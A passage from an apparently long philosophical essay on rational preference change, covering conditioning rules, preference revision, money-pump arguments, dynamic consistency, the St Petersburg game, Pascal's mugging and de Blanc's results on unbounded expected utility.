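| Chess | 8 | 6 |
| Choir, and the friend comes | 7 | 9 |
| Chess, and the friend comes | 10 | 8 |
| The friend comes | 7.6 | 8.8 |

The friend still makes a choir evening better by 1 and a chess evening better by 2. But the news that the friend is coming has become more welcome, because it is evidence of a choir evening. No probability has changed, so neither of the other two models could produce this result.

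Bradley proves that an agent's new preferences must come from its old ones by generalized conditioning if its preferences are consistent before and after the change, and if what it prefers on the supposition that any one of the Aᵢ is true does not change. The proof also assumes that the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit.

It is less clear that conditional preferences *should* stay the same. Bradley argues that how likely something is should make no difference to what we want on the supposition that it is true. He concedes that this doesn't settle the matter, because the probabilities of other things given that supposition may change too.

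Conditional probabilities change in some ordinary cases. Bradley once heard that magpies may dive-bomb anyone who disturbs a nest with young in it. This made him much more confident that a magpie would attack *if* it had young, but gave him no reason to change his mind about whether it had any. Suppose he had thought the chance of young was 0.4, and the chance of an attack was 0.1 with young and 0.05 without. If the chance of an attack with young rises to 0.7, the overall chance of an attack rises from 0.07 to 0.31, while the chance of young stays at 0.4.

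Bradley's rule for such cases, which he calls Adams conditioning after the philosopher Ernest Adams, changes the conditional probability and leaves the probability of the condition alone. Ordinary updating on the statement "either there are no young or the magpie will attack" would cut the chance of young from 0.4 to about 0.06, which is absurd. Changes in conditional probability can also affect preferences. A person who learns that red wine protects the heart and white wine doesn't may come to prefer red.

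Neither rule is reliable when the condition is something the agent might do. When Bradley becomes more confident that he will be late if he takes the bus, he also becomes less likely to take it, so the conditional probability and the probability of the condition both change. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, concludes that these methods are tools in what Jeffrey called the "art of judgment", not valid rules of inference.

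The choir example supports this modest description. The concert might also have made the singer want to concentrate, so the friend's chatter now spoils a choir evening. This breaks the assumption about conditional preferences, but we can restore it by dividing Thursdays into four kinds, according to the activity and whether the friend comes. If we divide finely enough, the formula will fit almost any change. The formula constrains the singer only after we have decided where the change began and how large it was.

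### Updating the utilities instead

Vassend (2021), in *Why change your beliefs rather than your desires?*, raises a more basic puzzle. Decision theorists normally change an agent's probabilities in response to evidence and leave its utilities alone, but the formal theory also allows them to change the utilities and leave the probabilities alone.

In the picnic example, the forecasters predict rain with probability 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it isn't, and the overall probability of a rain forecast is 0.41. Suppose the person hears a rain forecast but keeps their old probabilities of 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry weather. They instead multiply every utility in the rainy state by 0.9/0.41, or about 2.20, and every utility in the dry state by 0.2/0.41, or about 0.49.

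| | Rain (probability 0.3) | Dry (probability 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picnic, before the forecast | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Film, before the forecast | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Picnic, after the forecast | 0 | about 4.88 | about 3.4 |
| Film, after the forecast | about 13.17 | about 2.93 | 6 |

The values 3.4 and 6 are the same as those we got by updating the probabilities. This is because an expected utility is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state s by P(E | s)/P(E), and the sum is the same if we multiply the utilities by this factor instead. We could also split the factor between the probability and the utility, so there are infinitely many ways to reach the same choice.

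So we cannot tell from a person's choices between acts, even from their bets on the weather, whether they changed their utilities or their probabilities. Someone who has updated their utilities will accept worse odds on rain than before, because winnings in the rain are now worth more than twice as much to them.

However, the two people would have very different beliefs and concerns. After the forecast, the one who updated their utilities still thinks rain is unlikely, but cares four and a half times as much about what happens if it rains as about what happens if it doesn't. Once they are standing in a downpour, they will still give dry weather a probability of 0.7, but will no longer care at all about what happens if it is dry.

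We could tell them apart by asking which they would rather have, a film on a wet Saturday or a picnic on a dry one. Before the forecast, the dry picnic had the higher utility, 10 to 6, and updating the probabilities doesn't change that. Updating the utilities puts the film on a wet Saturday ahead, by about 13.17 to 4.88. If preferences are real mental states, the question has an answer, and a weather forecast seems a very poor reason for it to change. A theorist who thinks that preferences only describe choices may dismiss the question, because nobody can choose the weather.

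Savage's theory rules out such a change by requiring each outcome to have the same utility in every state. But this requirement is an assumption about how to describe outcomes, and we could satisfy it by listing "film in the rain" and "film in dry weather" as separate outcomes. The requirement also doesn't explain why evidence should change probabilities.

Vassend argues that nothing justifies updating only beliefs, and that there are good arguments for updating utilities as well. The natural reply is that probabilities do more than guide choice. In the example, about two thirds of rain forecasts are followed by rain, so someone who keeps saying 0.3 will be badly wrong about how often it rains after such a forecast. This seems a good reason to update the probabilities. But it relies on the idea that beliefs should fit the world, which isn't part of the formal theory of choice, so Vassend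 can accept it and still be right about the formalism.

The puzzle also gives only limited support to the view that fundamental preferences can change rationally, because the factor for each state is the same for every outcome in it. In dry weather, the film was worth six tenths as much as the picnic, and it still is after the forecast, since 2.93 is six tenths of 4.88. A person who grows fonder of the cinema after a run of good films might come to value a film at eight tenths of a dry picnic. Moving the forecast's factor from the probabilities to the utilities cannot produce that change.

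### Accepting a new preference

The rules so far require numbers, but people often know only which of two things they prefer. In *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, Lang and van der Torre (2008) describe derived change without numbers. Someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate, then learns that it was made with old fish. They still rank eating fresh sushi above not eating, and not eating above eating bad sushi. But they now regard bad sushi, rather than fresh, as the normal case, so they stop wanting to eat. Lang and van der Torre contrast this with a person who grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to prefer another. This person acquires a new preference directly and has to fit it in with the old ones.

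Several theorists model this on AGM, a theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Under AGM, someone who accepts a new belief must remain consistent and should give up no more of their old beliefs than they have to.

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, apply this to a ranking of three items. Suppose a traveller prefers the mountains to the city and the city to the seaside, and therefore prefers the mountains to the seaside. Then they come to prefer the seaside to the mountains. If they simply add this preference to the old ones, they will prefer the mountains to the city, the city to the seaside and the seaside to the mountains, which is a cycle. There are three ways out:

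- keep the mountains above the city, which gives seaside, mountains, city
- keep the city above the seaside, which gives city, seaside, mountains
- give up both, and rank only the seaside above the mountains.

The instruction to change as little as possible does not select one of these. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson measures a change by adding the number of preferences lost to the number gained. The first two ways out each lose two preferences and gain two, and the third loses three and gains one, so all three score 4. A complete reversal to seaside, city, mountains scores 6, so it is excluded.

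Haret and Wallner therefore also rank the old *comparisons* by how firmly the traveller holds them. If the traveller holds "mountains above city" more firmly than "city above seaside", the result is the first ranking. If the two are equally firm, the traveller gives up both. Suppose there was also a fourth option, staying at home, ranked below the seaside. That comparison isn't part of the cycle, so the traveller keeps it in either case, and the first ranking becomes seaside, mountains, city, home.

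They prove that any revision method that meets their conditions behaves as if it followed such a ranking of comparisons. Hansson similarly marks some preferences as looser than others. A reader who decides that *The Lord of the Rings* is better than *Dune* might loosen their preferences among novels but not among travel guides, and would then rearrange the novels first.

Hansson's approach also covers losing a preference, gaining a new option and losing an option. Gaining an option can overturn an existing preference. Cadilhac, Asher, Lascarides and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *Preference Change*, describe a woman who prefers fish to soup. She tries a delicious soup, asks what is in it, and finds that she now prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. She had never heard of turmeric, so she could not have ranked that soup beforehand, and discovering it overturned her general preference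 for fish.

*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2013) compares Hansson's model with Bradley's and criticises Bradley's for being unrealistic and for leaving out the gaps in people's preferences and the similarity between old and new ones. Bradley's formula keeps conditional preferences fixed, but it isn't designed to find the new preferences closest to the old ones. Hansson's model has no probabilities, though, so it can't describe the guest choosing a wine.

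Strohmaier and Messerli report three reasons from Grüne-Yanoff for a person to change their preferences as little as possible. Changing preferences takes mental effort. People may have worked hard to form the old ones, for instance by reading two very long biographies before deciding which was better. And people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans. These are sensible reasons for not disturbing other preferences, but they count just as much against adopting the new one. If the traveller wants to save effort and protect their plans, they would do best to keep preferring the mountains. The model avoids this conclusion only by requiring them to accept the new preference at the start.

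### What could serve as evidence for a utility

Each of these rules starts with a change that comes from outside the rule, then adjusts everything else to fit. For Jeffrey, that change is the probability of 0.8 for red cloth, for Bradley it is the utility of 8 for choir, and for Haret and Wallner it is the preference for the seaside. So far, beliefs and preferences are much alike.

The two cases differ in what we can do if we doubt the first change. The person with the cloth can carry it to a window. Daylight is a better guide to its colour than candlelight, and we can explain why without knowing what the person wants or already believes about the cloth. Other people can look too, and those who disagreed by candlelight will mostly agree at the window. It is hard to say what the singer could do to check that choir is worth 8.

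A rule for changing utilities might be based on the experience that caused the change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who both prefer medicine to physics and both see a patient die. Neither learns anything new about medicine, since both already knew that patients die. Doyle switches to physics and Paris doesn't. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that Paris was more *committed* to her preference, meaning that it would take a more intense experience to change it. This may well explain who changes and who doesn't. But intensity is a poor substitute for evidence, because a car crash or a drug can be as intense as a concert. Similarly, a loud noise might make someone looking at a cloth by candlelight conclude that it was red, even though the noise is no evidence of the cloth's color.

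Better conditions for judging are a more promising candidate. Most people would trust their wish for an expensive holiday more if it survived a night's sleep, and the morning seems to be a better time to judge the wish, just as the window is a better place to judge the cloth. Cadilhac and colleagues explain this by the person's further preference not to be impulsive, which they also use to explain why the same person should ignore the hawkers in a market. But if the morning is better because the person dislikes being impulsive, then the person is using one preference to check another, and someone who valued spontaneity would have an equally good reason to trust the evening.

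The remaining possibility is that there are truths about what is good, and that evidence for them is evidence for what to want. Lewis raised a problem for a simple version of this view, which equates the strength of a desire with the probability that its object is good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* refutes every form of the simple version that has only two levels of goodness, without assuming, as Lewis did, that learning a proposition leaves its desirability unchanged. The paper then shows that a version with many levels, which ties desires to the *expected* amount of goodness, is consistent with Bayesian decision theory.

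On such a version, the singer could treat the concert as evidence that choir is better than they had thought, and revise their view by ordinary updating. But the version is consistent only if the contents of propositions about value are allowed to change. "The cloth is red" describes the same possibilities by candlelight and at the window, so the second look can correct the first. If "choir is worth 8" need not describe the same possibilities before and after the concert, the singer's later judgement may not be a better answer to their original question.

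## Whether change that is not updating exposes an agent to loss

Even if nothing can be evidence for a fundamental preference, an agent might have practical reasons not to let its preferences change. The usual argument is that an agent who changes other than by updating can be exploited by a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent certainly worse off.

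### Paying to end up where one started

Suppose a traveller has booked a week at the seaside for next August. On Monday they prefer the mountains and pay a trader £1 to swap the booking for one there. By Tuesday they prefer the seaside and pay another £1 to swap back. They now have their original booking and £2 less, although on both days they thought it would be bad to lose £2 for nothing.

These trades alone don't show that the traveller did anything wrong, because someone who changes preferences only by updating could make them too. If Monday's news was that a new railway would reach the mountains by August, and Tuesday's was that the builders had gone bankrupt, it would be sensible to swap and then swap back. But nobody could have counted on Tuesday's news. The trader can be sure of a profit only by knowing on Monday that the traveller's preference is about to reverse.

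The loss counts against the traveller only if they know this too. Rabinowicz, a philosopher who discusses money pumps and Dutch books together, requires that the exploiter know no more than the agent. Losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality.

But a traveller who knows what is coming can avoid the loss by planning ahead. They will end up with the seaside booking either way, and accepting Monday's offer would leave them £2 poorer, so they refuse it. Since they want the mountains on Monday, they could also bind themselves, for example by paying £1 to swap for a mountain booking that nobody can exchange. The simple pump therefore works only on someone who foresees the change and does neither.

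### Dynamic consistency

A similar scheme works against some changes of belief. The person planning a picnic thought there was a 0.41 chance of hearing a rain forecast, and a chance of about 0.66 that it would rain if they heard one. Suppose a bookmaker knows that after hearing the forecast, the planner will put the chance of rain at only 0.5.

On Friday, the bookmaker sells them a ticket for £65 that pays £100 if it rains, and agrees to refund the price if rain is not forecast. They also pay £6.15 for a side bet that pays £15 if rain is forecast. Both prices are fair or better by their own probabilities. If rain is forecast, the bookmaker buys back the ticket for £50, which they now think is a fair price. They lose £15 on the ticket and collect £15 from the side bet, so they are down the £6.15 they paid for the side bet. If rain is not forecast, they get their £65 back and lose the same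 £6.15.

The scheme works because the person's plan on Friday does not match what they do on Saturday. Dynamic consistency rules this out. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, define it for an agent that ranks plans before receiving a signal and acts afterwards. Let f and g be two acts, s a signal, and H any plan for the other signals. The agent is dynamically consistent if, in every such case,

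it weakly prefers "f if s, otherwise H" to "g if s, otherwise H" beforehand

exactly when

it weakly prefers f to g after receiving s.

Noor and Yang review a theorem that connects this condition to updating. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility before and after the signal, with the same utility function both times. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if we can represent it as a Bayesian updater under some reading of its signals. The reading is a set of probabilities π(s | ω), one for each signal s in each state ω. If p₀ is the agent's initial probability function, then

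π(s | ω) = p₀(ω and s) / p₀(ω),

and the agent's later probability for each state is the one that Bayes' rule gives when we use π.

The proof compares two plans that differ only in what the person does after a rain forecast. The plans have the same outcome if rain is not forecast, so the person's Friday ranking of them depends on how probable they think each kind of weather is, given a rain forecast. If their Saturday ranking of the acts always matches their Friday ranking of the plans, they must be using those same probabilities on Saturday, as updating prescribes.

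The phrase "some reading of its signals" allows many readings, including ones that differ from the official figures. Suppose another person also moves to 0.5 on hearing the forecast, but has never entirely trusted the forecasters. They think the radio predicts rain with probability 0.7 when it will rain and 0.3 when it won't, instead of the official 0.9 and 0.2. Their initial probability of rain is 0.3, so Bayes' rule takes them to exactly 0.5. On Friday they would pay only £50 for the bookmaker's ticket, so the scheme fails.

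In Noor and Yang's model, such a person mixes the official account of the forecast with a private theory of its source. The figures here fit someone who thinks the forecast has a 4/7 chance of being genuine and a 3/7 chance of coming from a person who announces rain 43 per cent of the time, whatever the weather.

### What the theorem implies for preferences

The theorem assumes stable tastes, so it doesn't prove that tastes ought to be stable. But the traveller's change violates dynamic consistency, because on Monday they wanted the mountain booking for Tuesday, whatever happened overnight, and on Tuesday they preferred the other one. Anyone who reverses a preference between two outcomes without having planned to also violates it.

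People sometimes plan for a change of taste. Pettigrew likes sorbet on Mondays and chocolate on Fridays, and on Monday he already wants to have chocolate on Friday. He is dynamically consistent, and no trader can profit from the change in his tastes. The condition therefore rules out only changes that the earlier self would not have chosen to act on.

An agent can satisfy the condition without having updated. In Vassend's puzzle, an agent who changes their utilities instead of their probabilities chooses the same acts as one who updates. Because the first agent carries out their plans, the theorem represents them as an updater with fixed utilities.

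We also infer the agent's interpretation of the signals from their preferences, and the theorem doesn't require that interpretation to be sensible. Suppose someone always becomes gloomy about the weather after a bad night's sleep, and already bets the evening before as if bad nights predicted rain. We can represent them as updating on how they slept, even if only their mood changed in the morning. Noor and Yang point out that if we ask only whether *some* interpretation makes an agent Bayesian, we place few restrictions on that interpretation. They ask for a plausible explanation of why the agent would interpret the signals that way, and theirs is that the agent distrusts the source.

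*Conservative Updating* (Kovach 2021) proposes an axiom weaker than dynamic consistency, called Dynamic Conservatism. In the paper's example, someone favours coal but concedes that alternative energy would be better if the climate is changing, and then learns that it is. Dynamic consistency requires them to switch, but Dynamic Conservatism lets them stay with coal because the news conflicts with their original preference. It requires them to prefer alternative energy after the news only if they already preferred it before and also thought it better if the climate is changing.

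Kovach proves that an expected-utility maximiser who obeys this axiom ends up between the old probabilities and the updated ones:

new probability = δ × old probability + (1 − δ) × updated probability,

where δ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how conservative the person is about that piece of news. Take a picnicker with a δ of 0.8. After a rain forecast, their probability for rain rises from 0.3 to only about 0.37. The picnic is still worth about 6.3 to them and the film 6, so they go on the picnic, although on Friday they preferred the film in the event of such a forecast.

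The traveller also violates the weaker axiom, Dynamic Conservatism. They preferred the mountains on Monday, both outright and as a plan for Tuesday, so the axiom requires them to keep preferring the mountains. It allows people to be slow to change their minds, but the traveller changed theirs without any news.

Kovach accepts that conservatism leads to mistakes in individual choice, but mentions a finding that it can help in dealing with others, because someone who wants to persuade a conservative listener may have to supply more accurate information. Conservatism may therefore be worth having even if it loses a person money to a bookmaker.

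### A pump that foresight does not stop

The strongest money pumps target people whose preferences form a cycle at a single time. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with the original example, from 1955. An academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, they prefer the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship, because the difference in salary is large. A dean can charge them $20 for each swap, from full to assistant to associate and back to full, and do the same the next day.

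If the academic knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers, they can protect themselves by planning ahead. They can see that after a second swap they would pay for the third and be back where they started, so they stop after the first, with a post they prefer to the original one. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), described an exploiter who repeats rejected offers and can profit even from people who plan ahead. But Gustafsson explains that such a scheme depends on what the agent expects to do after making an irrational choice, and someone who has just chosen irrationally may have no reason to trust themselves to choose rationally next time.

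Gustafsson therefore prefers a version in which the dean asks for the money first. The academic has the contract for the full professorship and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping if the academic accepts one.

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. If they refuse, they can swap it for the associate post.
3. If they refuse again, they can swap it for the assistant post or keep it for nothing.

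The academic reasons backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, they would take the assistant post, which they prefer to the full professorship. At the second, they are therefore in effect choosing between the associate post and the assistant post, and they would take the associate post. At the first, they are in effect choosing between the full professorship for $20 and the associate post. They pay the $20, although they could have kept the professorship for free by refusing every offer.

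Gustafsson uses money pumps like this one to defend Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. For Continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump, in which an agent who violates the axiom will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in probabilities. This looks odd, but it is not a certain loss.

These arguments do not apply directly to the traveller, because Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant. He says that revising one's preferences does not seem irrational. He argues that if someone has to give up circular preferences to escape exploitation, those preferences were defective. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, argues that we can see the defect without any trades. Someone with circular preferences who chooses once from all three posts will prefer another post to whichever one they choose. The traveller does not have this problem on Monday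 or on Tuesday.

The threat of a money pump can be a reason to change one's preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a reader who prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe, and who starts to prefer Melville to Goethe on realising that transitivity requires it. If the reader had previously preferred Goethe to Melville, they would be changing a preference for the sake of coherence, without learning anything new about the books.

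### Foreseen changes and conflicting selves

We can adapt Gustafsson's idea to preferences that change, which gives a better argument against the traveller than the simple pump did. Suppose that on Monday the traveller has the mountain booking they want. They know that on Tuesday they will prefer the seaside, and that the trader will then offer to swap the bookings for £1. On Monday the trader offers to stay away if the traveller pays 50p.

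If they refuse, they will end up at the seaside with £1 less, which they dislike on Monday. So they pay 50p and keep the mountain booking. Yet they could have kept it for nothing by turning down both offers. Even on Tuesday, when they would rather go to the seaside, they think it is worse to have the mountain booking without the 50p than with it. Foresight doesn't prevent this loss, since they pay because they foresee what will happen if they refuse.

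Foreseeable change does cost the agent money here, but it is less clear that this shows anyone to be irrational. The 50p buys protection from a later self with different aims, just as Gandhi might pay someone to keep the murder pill away from him. A defender of fixed ends will say, correctly, that a person with stable values wouldn't need this protection. But people also pay for locks because others want their belongings, and that doesn't show that anyone's preferences are incoherent.

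*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015) borrows a character from Parfit to show how a person's earlier and later selves can together cause a loss without any trader. A Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist at twenty and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist at sixty, when he will inherit $100,000. At twenty, he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes. At sixty, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he does both, the gifts will cancel out.

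| Gifts | His ranking at twenty | His ranking at sixty |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing only | best | worst |
| Neither | second | second |
| Both | third | third |
| Right-wing only | worst | best |

At twenty, he does better by signing, no matter what he does later, and at sixty he does better by giving to the right, no matter what he did earlier. So he makes both gifts, although at both ages he would rather have made neither.

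Hedden compares a person's selves at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did. Each player can be rational even though together they do badly. Hedden thinks that what a person ought to do depends on the decisions open to them now. The young nobleman cannot now decide what he will do at sixty, so the bad result does not show that his preferences are irrational.

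Gustafsson replies that a prisoner's dilemma requires players who want different things. In his own examples, a person's successive selves have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones chose, so they should be able to coordinate. This is a good reply for those examples, but the nobleman's selves want different things, so Hedden's defence still works for the nobleman and the traveller.

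### Keeping to a plan

Resolute choice, in which a person holds their later selves to a plan, might seem the obvious way to avoid these losses. The academic could decide to refuse all three of the dean's offers and keep the professorship without losing anything, and the traveller could decide to refuse both of the trader's offers.

Gustafsson considers six accounts of how resolve could work and rejects them all as replies to money pumps. One account says that the agent keeps to the plan while preferring to abandon it, but he thinks it is irrational to choose against everything one cares about at that moment. Another says that adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. This avoids the loss, but only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise. A third says that the plan makes it impossible to do anything else. People don't normally lose the ability to break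 a resolution, and if they can bind themselves in advance, that is a further option that the original problem left out, and it may have its own drawbacks.

An agent might also care about keeping to plans or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake about sunk costs. Once the chance to keep something without paying is gone, he sees no reason to care that it existed.

A related reply is that agents have preferences over whole histories. In a LessWrong discussion, *a confusion about preference orderings*, a commenter notes that money pumps seem to depend on preferences ranking states at a time. If the traveller wanted a day of looking forward to the mountains followed by a week at the seaside, £2 may have been a fair price. Gustafsson would allow this reply only if it is rational to care about the difference between the histories. Caring seems rational in the traveller's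 case, but not when the only difference is that someone made money out of the agent.

If Gustafsson is right about resolve, dynamic consistency becomes harder to defend as a requirement on people whose values change. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about. On Tuesday the traveller can have either holiday, and wants the seaside. They planned on Monday to go to the mountains, but on his assumption that plan gives them no reason to go. Anyone who argues that they should still follow it would need another reason, such as the loss they will suffer if they don't.

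### Losses by the old values and the new

Whether an agent whose values change suffers a loss often depends on which values we use to measure it. When Blandine gave up music for physics, she became worse off by her old values and better off by her new ones. She might have sold her instruments cheaply, paid for a physics course, and still thought the money well spent. To call this a loss, we would have to assume that her old values were the right ones to judge by. The money pumps avoid this assumption by leaving the agent with something she ranks lower both before and after the change.

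A single change that nobody foresees cannot reliably produce such a loss. Blandine pays once for the switch and gets what she now wants. A trader could profit from her further only by knowing that she was about to return to music, and if her changes of heart were that predictable, she could probably predict them too. Frequent changes are more dangerous, because a trader can charge for every swap. Even then, the agent could refuse any trade that would return it to where it started with less money, much as Stuart Armstrong's "unlosing agents" do.

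Some people infer from money pumps that any sufficiently capable agent, such as an advanced AI system, will behave like an expected-utility maximiser, because otherwise others could exploit it. But an agent loses nothing by being open to trades that nobody will ever offer. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. Gustafsson would answer that exploitability reveals a defect even if nobody ever exploits the agent. This may be a good answer about what rationality requires, but it gives us little reason to predict that capable agents will lack the defect.

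Consistent preferences also give little protection against the usual ways people are exploited. Fraudsters rely on false information, and exploitative employers rely on workers' need for money. An agent with limited time might do better to learn about finance than to remove every inconsistency from its preferences.

Some successful institutions are open to money pumps. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. Democracies change their aims when a new party wins an election, and everyone may know the election date in advance. One government may prefer policy A to B, the next B to C, and the one after that C to A. Other countries could exploit this, and perhaps sometimes do, but voters would lose a great deal more if every government had to keep its predecessor's aims.

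## How a large enough prize reverses a preference between acts

Money pumps work on agents whose preferences are circular or about to change, so they don't work on someone who has stable, consistent preferences and updates correctly. But if there is no limit to how much utility an outcome can have for that person, a single offer from a stranger may be enough to persuade them to do almost anything.

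### The St Petersburg game

The oldest gamble of this kind dates from 1713, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version with a die in a letter. In the standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* sets out, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so they all add the same amount to the expected winnings:

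½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit. A player who maximises expected winnings should therefore pay any price for a single game, despite a three in four chance of winning $4 or less.

Gabriel Cramér replied in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, then Cramér's version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin, is worth only about as much as a guaranteed 2.9 coins. But this reply fails if the prizes grow faster. If the player wins 4 dollars when the first heads comes on the first toss, 16 on the second and 64 on the third, the square roots are 2, 4 and 8, and the expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + … again. Modern versions state the prizes directly in units of utility, so it doesn't matter how quickly extra money loses its value to people.

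The player always wins a finite amount. But whatever they win is worth less to them than another game, so they would give it back and pay a fee to play again.

Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers this game is a liar, because no bank could cover every prize. If the bank can pay at most 2³⁰ dollars (a little over a billion), the expected winnings are only $31. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answered that the player only has to give the offer some chance of being genuine. One trillionth of an infinite expectation is still infinite, so a barely credible promise is enough, and the coin is hardly needed.

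### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should wager on God, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything finite. Standard decision theory can resist this argument because infinite rewards violate its Continuity axiom. If salvation is infinitely good, any chance of it, however small, is better than a dollar, and having no chance is worse, so no lottery between salvation and nothing is exactly as good as a dollar. But Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that a finite reward would have been enough for Pascal. His audience is finite, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of them gives to God's existence. A large enough finite reward compensates for even that probability, without violating Continuity.

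Eliezer Yudkowsky named the finite problem in *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007). In his story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. In *Pascal’s mugging* (2009), Bostrom turned the threat into an offer. As *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* explains, this change matters because an agent can commit to ignoring all blackmail, but that policy does not cover a stranger who offers a trade.

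In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice its contents tomorrow, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal refuses. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his word, and Pascal says perhaps one in a thousand, so the mugger offers two thousand times the contents, or 20,000 livres. Pascal objects that this promise is much less credible than a promise of 100 livres.

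The mugger then says he has magic powers, and asks Pascal how probable it is that he has them and will use them to keep *any* promise he makes that night. Pascal puts the probability at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, and he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, less the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

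In general, if paying costs c units of utility and the victim believes the promise with probability p, paying is the better act whenever the prize V satisfies

p × V > c, or equivalently V > c / p.

If the probability of receiving the prize is 10⁻²⁰ and the victim must give up 5 units to the mugger, any prize above 5 × 10²⁰ units is enough to reverse the victim's preference. Becoming a thousand times more sceptical doesn't help the victim if the mugger can make the prize a thousand times larger.

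### Prizes that outgrow their improbability

The formula assumes that p stays constant as V grows, but Pascal's first instinct was that it wouldn't. Yudkowsky argues that, on a standard way of assigning probabilities, p may fall, but much too slowly to offset the growth in V.

The standard way to assign initial probabilities is a version of Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses. Solomonoff induction makes this exact by treating each hypothesis as a computer program and halving its initial probability for every extra binary digit in the program. But a short description can specify a huge number. Suppose each extra character in a promise divides its probability by 100. If a mugger promises "9^9" happy days instead of "9", he adds two characters, so his promise becomes 10,000 times less probable. But the prize rises from 9 to 387,420,489 days, which is about 43 million times as much,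 so the expected value of the offer is more than 4,000 times as high. Adding two more characters to make "9^9^9" divides the probability by another 10,000, but raises the prize to a number with about 370 million digits.

Yudkowsky's own number is far bigger than that. His mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number written in the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation. One arrow means an ordinary power, two arrows mean a tower of powers, and each further arrow repeats the operation before it. 3↑↑3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes. Magic powers take a long program to describe, so the threat starts out extremely improbable. But Yudkowsky notes that even multiplying the number of lives by a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1, would make practically no difference to it.

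Yudkowsky worried that an AI designed to follow Solomonoff's rule would reason like this and act on the result, whereas a person would laugh at the mugger. He also wondered whether people are right to laugh, and offered no solution.

### When expected utility does not exist

The mathematician Peter de Blanc had discussed a variant of the problem with Yudkowsky in 2006. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for some agents it arises without any mugger. His agent chooses inputs to an unknown environment, which returns an output for each, and it cares about the outputs. He makes three assumptions:

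- the agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far
- some computable rule gives a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities
- the agent's utilities are unbounded, and their size is always at least that of some computable function that is also unbounded.

It follows that every input the agent hasn't yet tried has an undefined expected utility.

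The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. If all computer programs are listed in order, let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. No computable function stays above B forever, because for any such function f, some program at a position n on the list produces a number larger than f(n). For every program that produces a number, there is an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then delivers an outcome whose utility is at least that large in absolute value. By the second assumption, the probabilities of these environments can shrink only at a computable rate. So for infinitely many of them, the absolute value of the utility is larger than 1 divided by the probability, and the product of utility and probability is at least 1 in absolute value. An infinite sum can converge only if its terms shrink towards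 zero, and these don't, even if some are positive and others negative.

De Blanc concludes that, under these assumptions, computable utilities always have a well-defined expectation if and only if they are bounded. His *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that interact repeatedly with their environment. If utility has no upper limit in that setting, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

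The theorem is correct, but few people resemble the agent it describes. De Blanc himself thinks the most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. The first assumption is also demanding, because nobody considers every computable environment. Without it, though, an agent could give some environment a probability of zero, and could then never come to believe in that environment by updating, whatever it saw.

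If de Blanc's assumptions do hold, the agent can't compare its options, so a mugger has no preference to reverse. *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* points out that a utility function is meant to pick out the best action, which is impossible when no action has a value. An agent can be mugged only if it has unbounded utilities but still assigns finite values to its ordinary options, perhaps because it considers only a limited range of possibilities.

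### Reversing any preference

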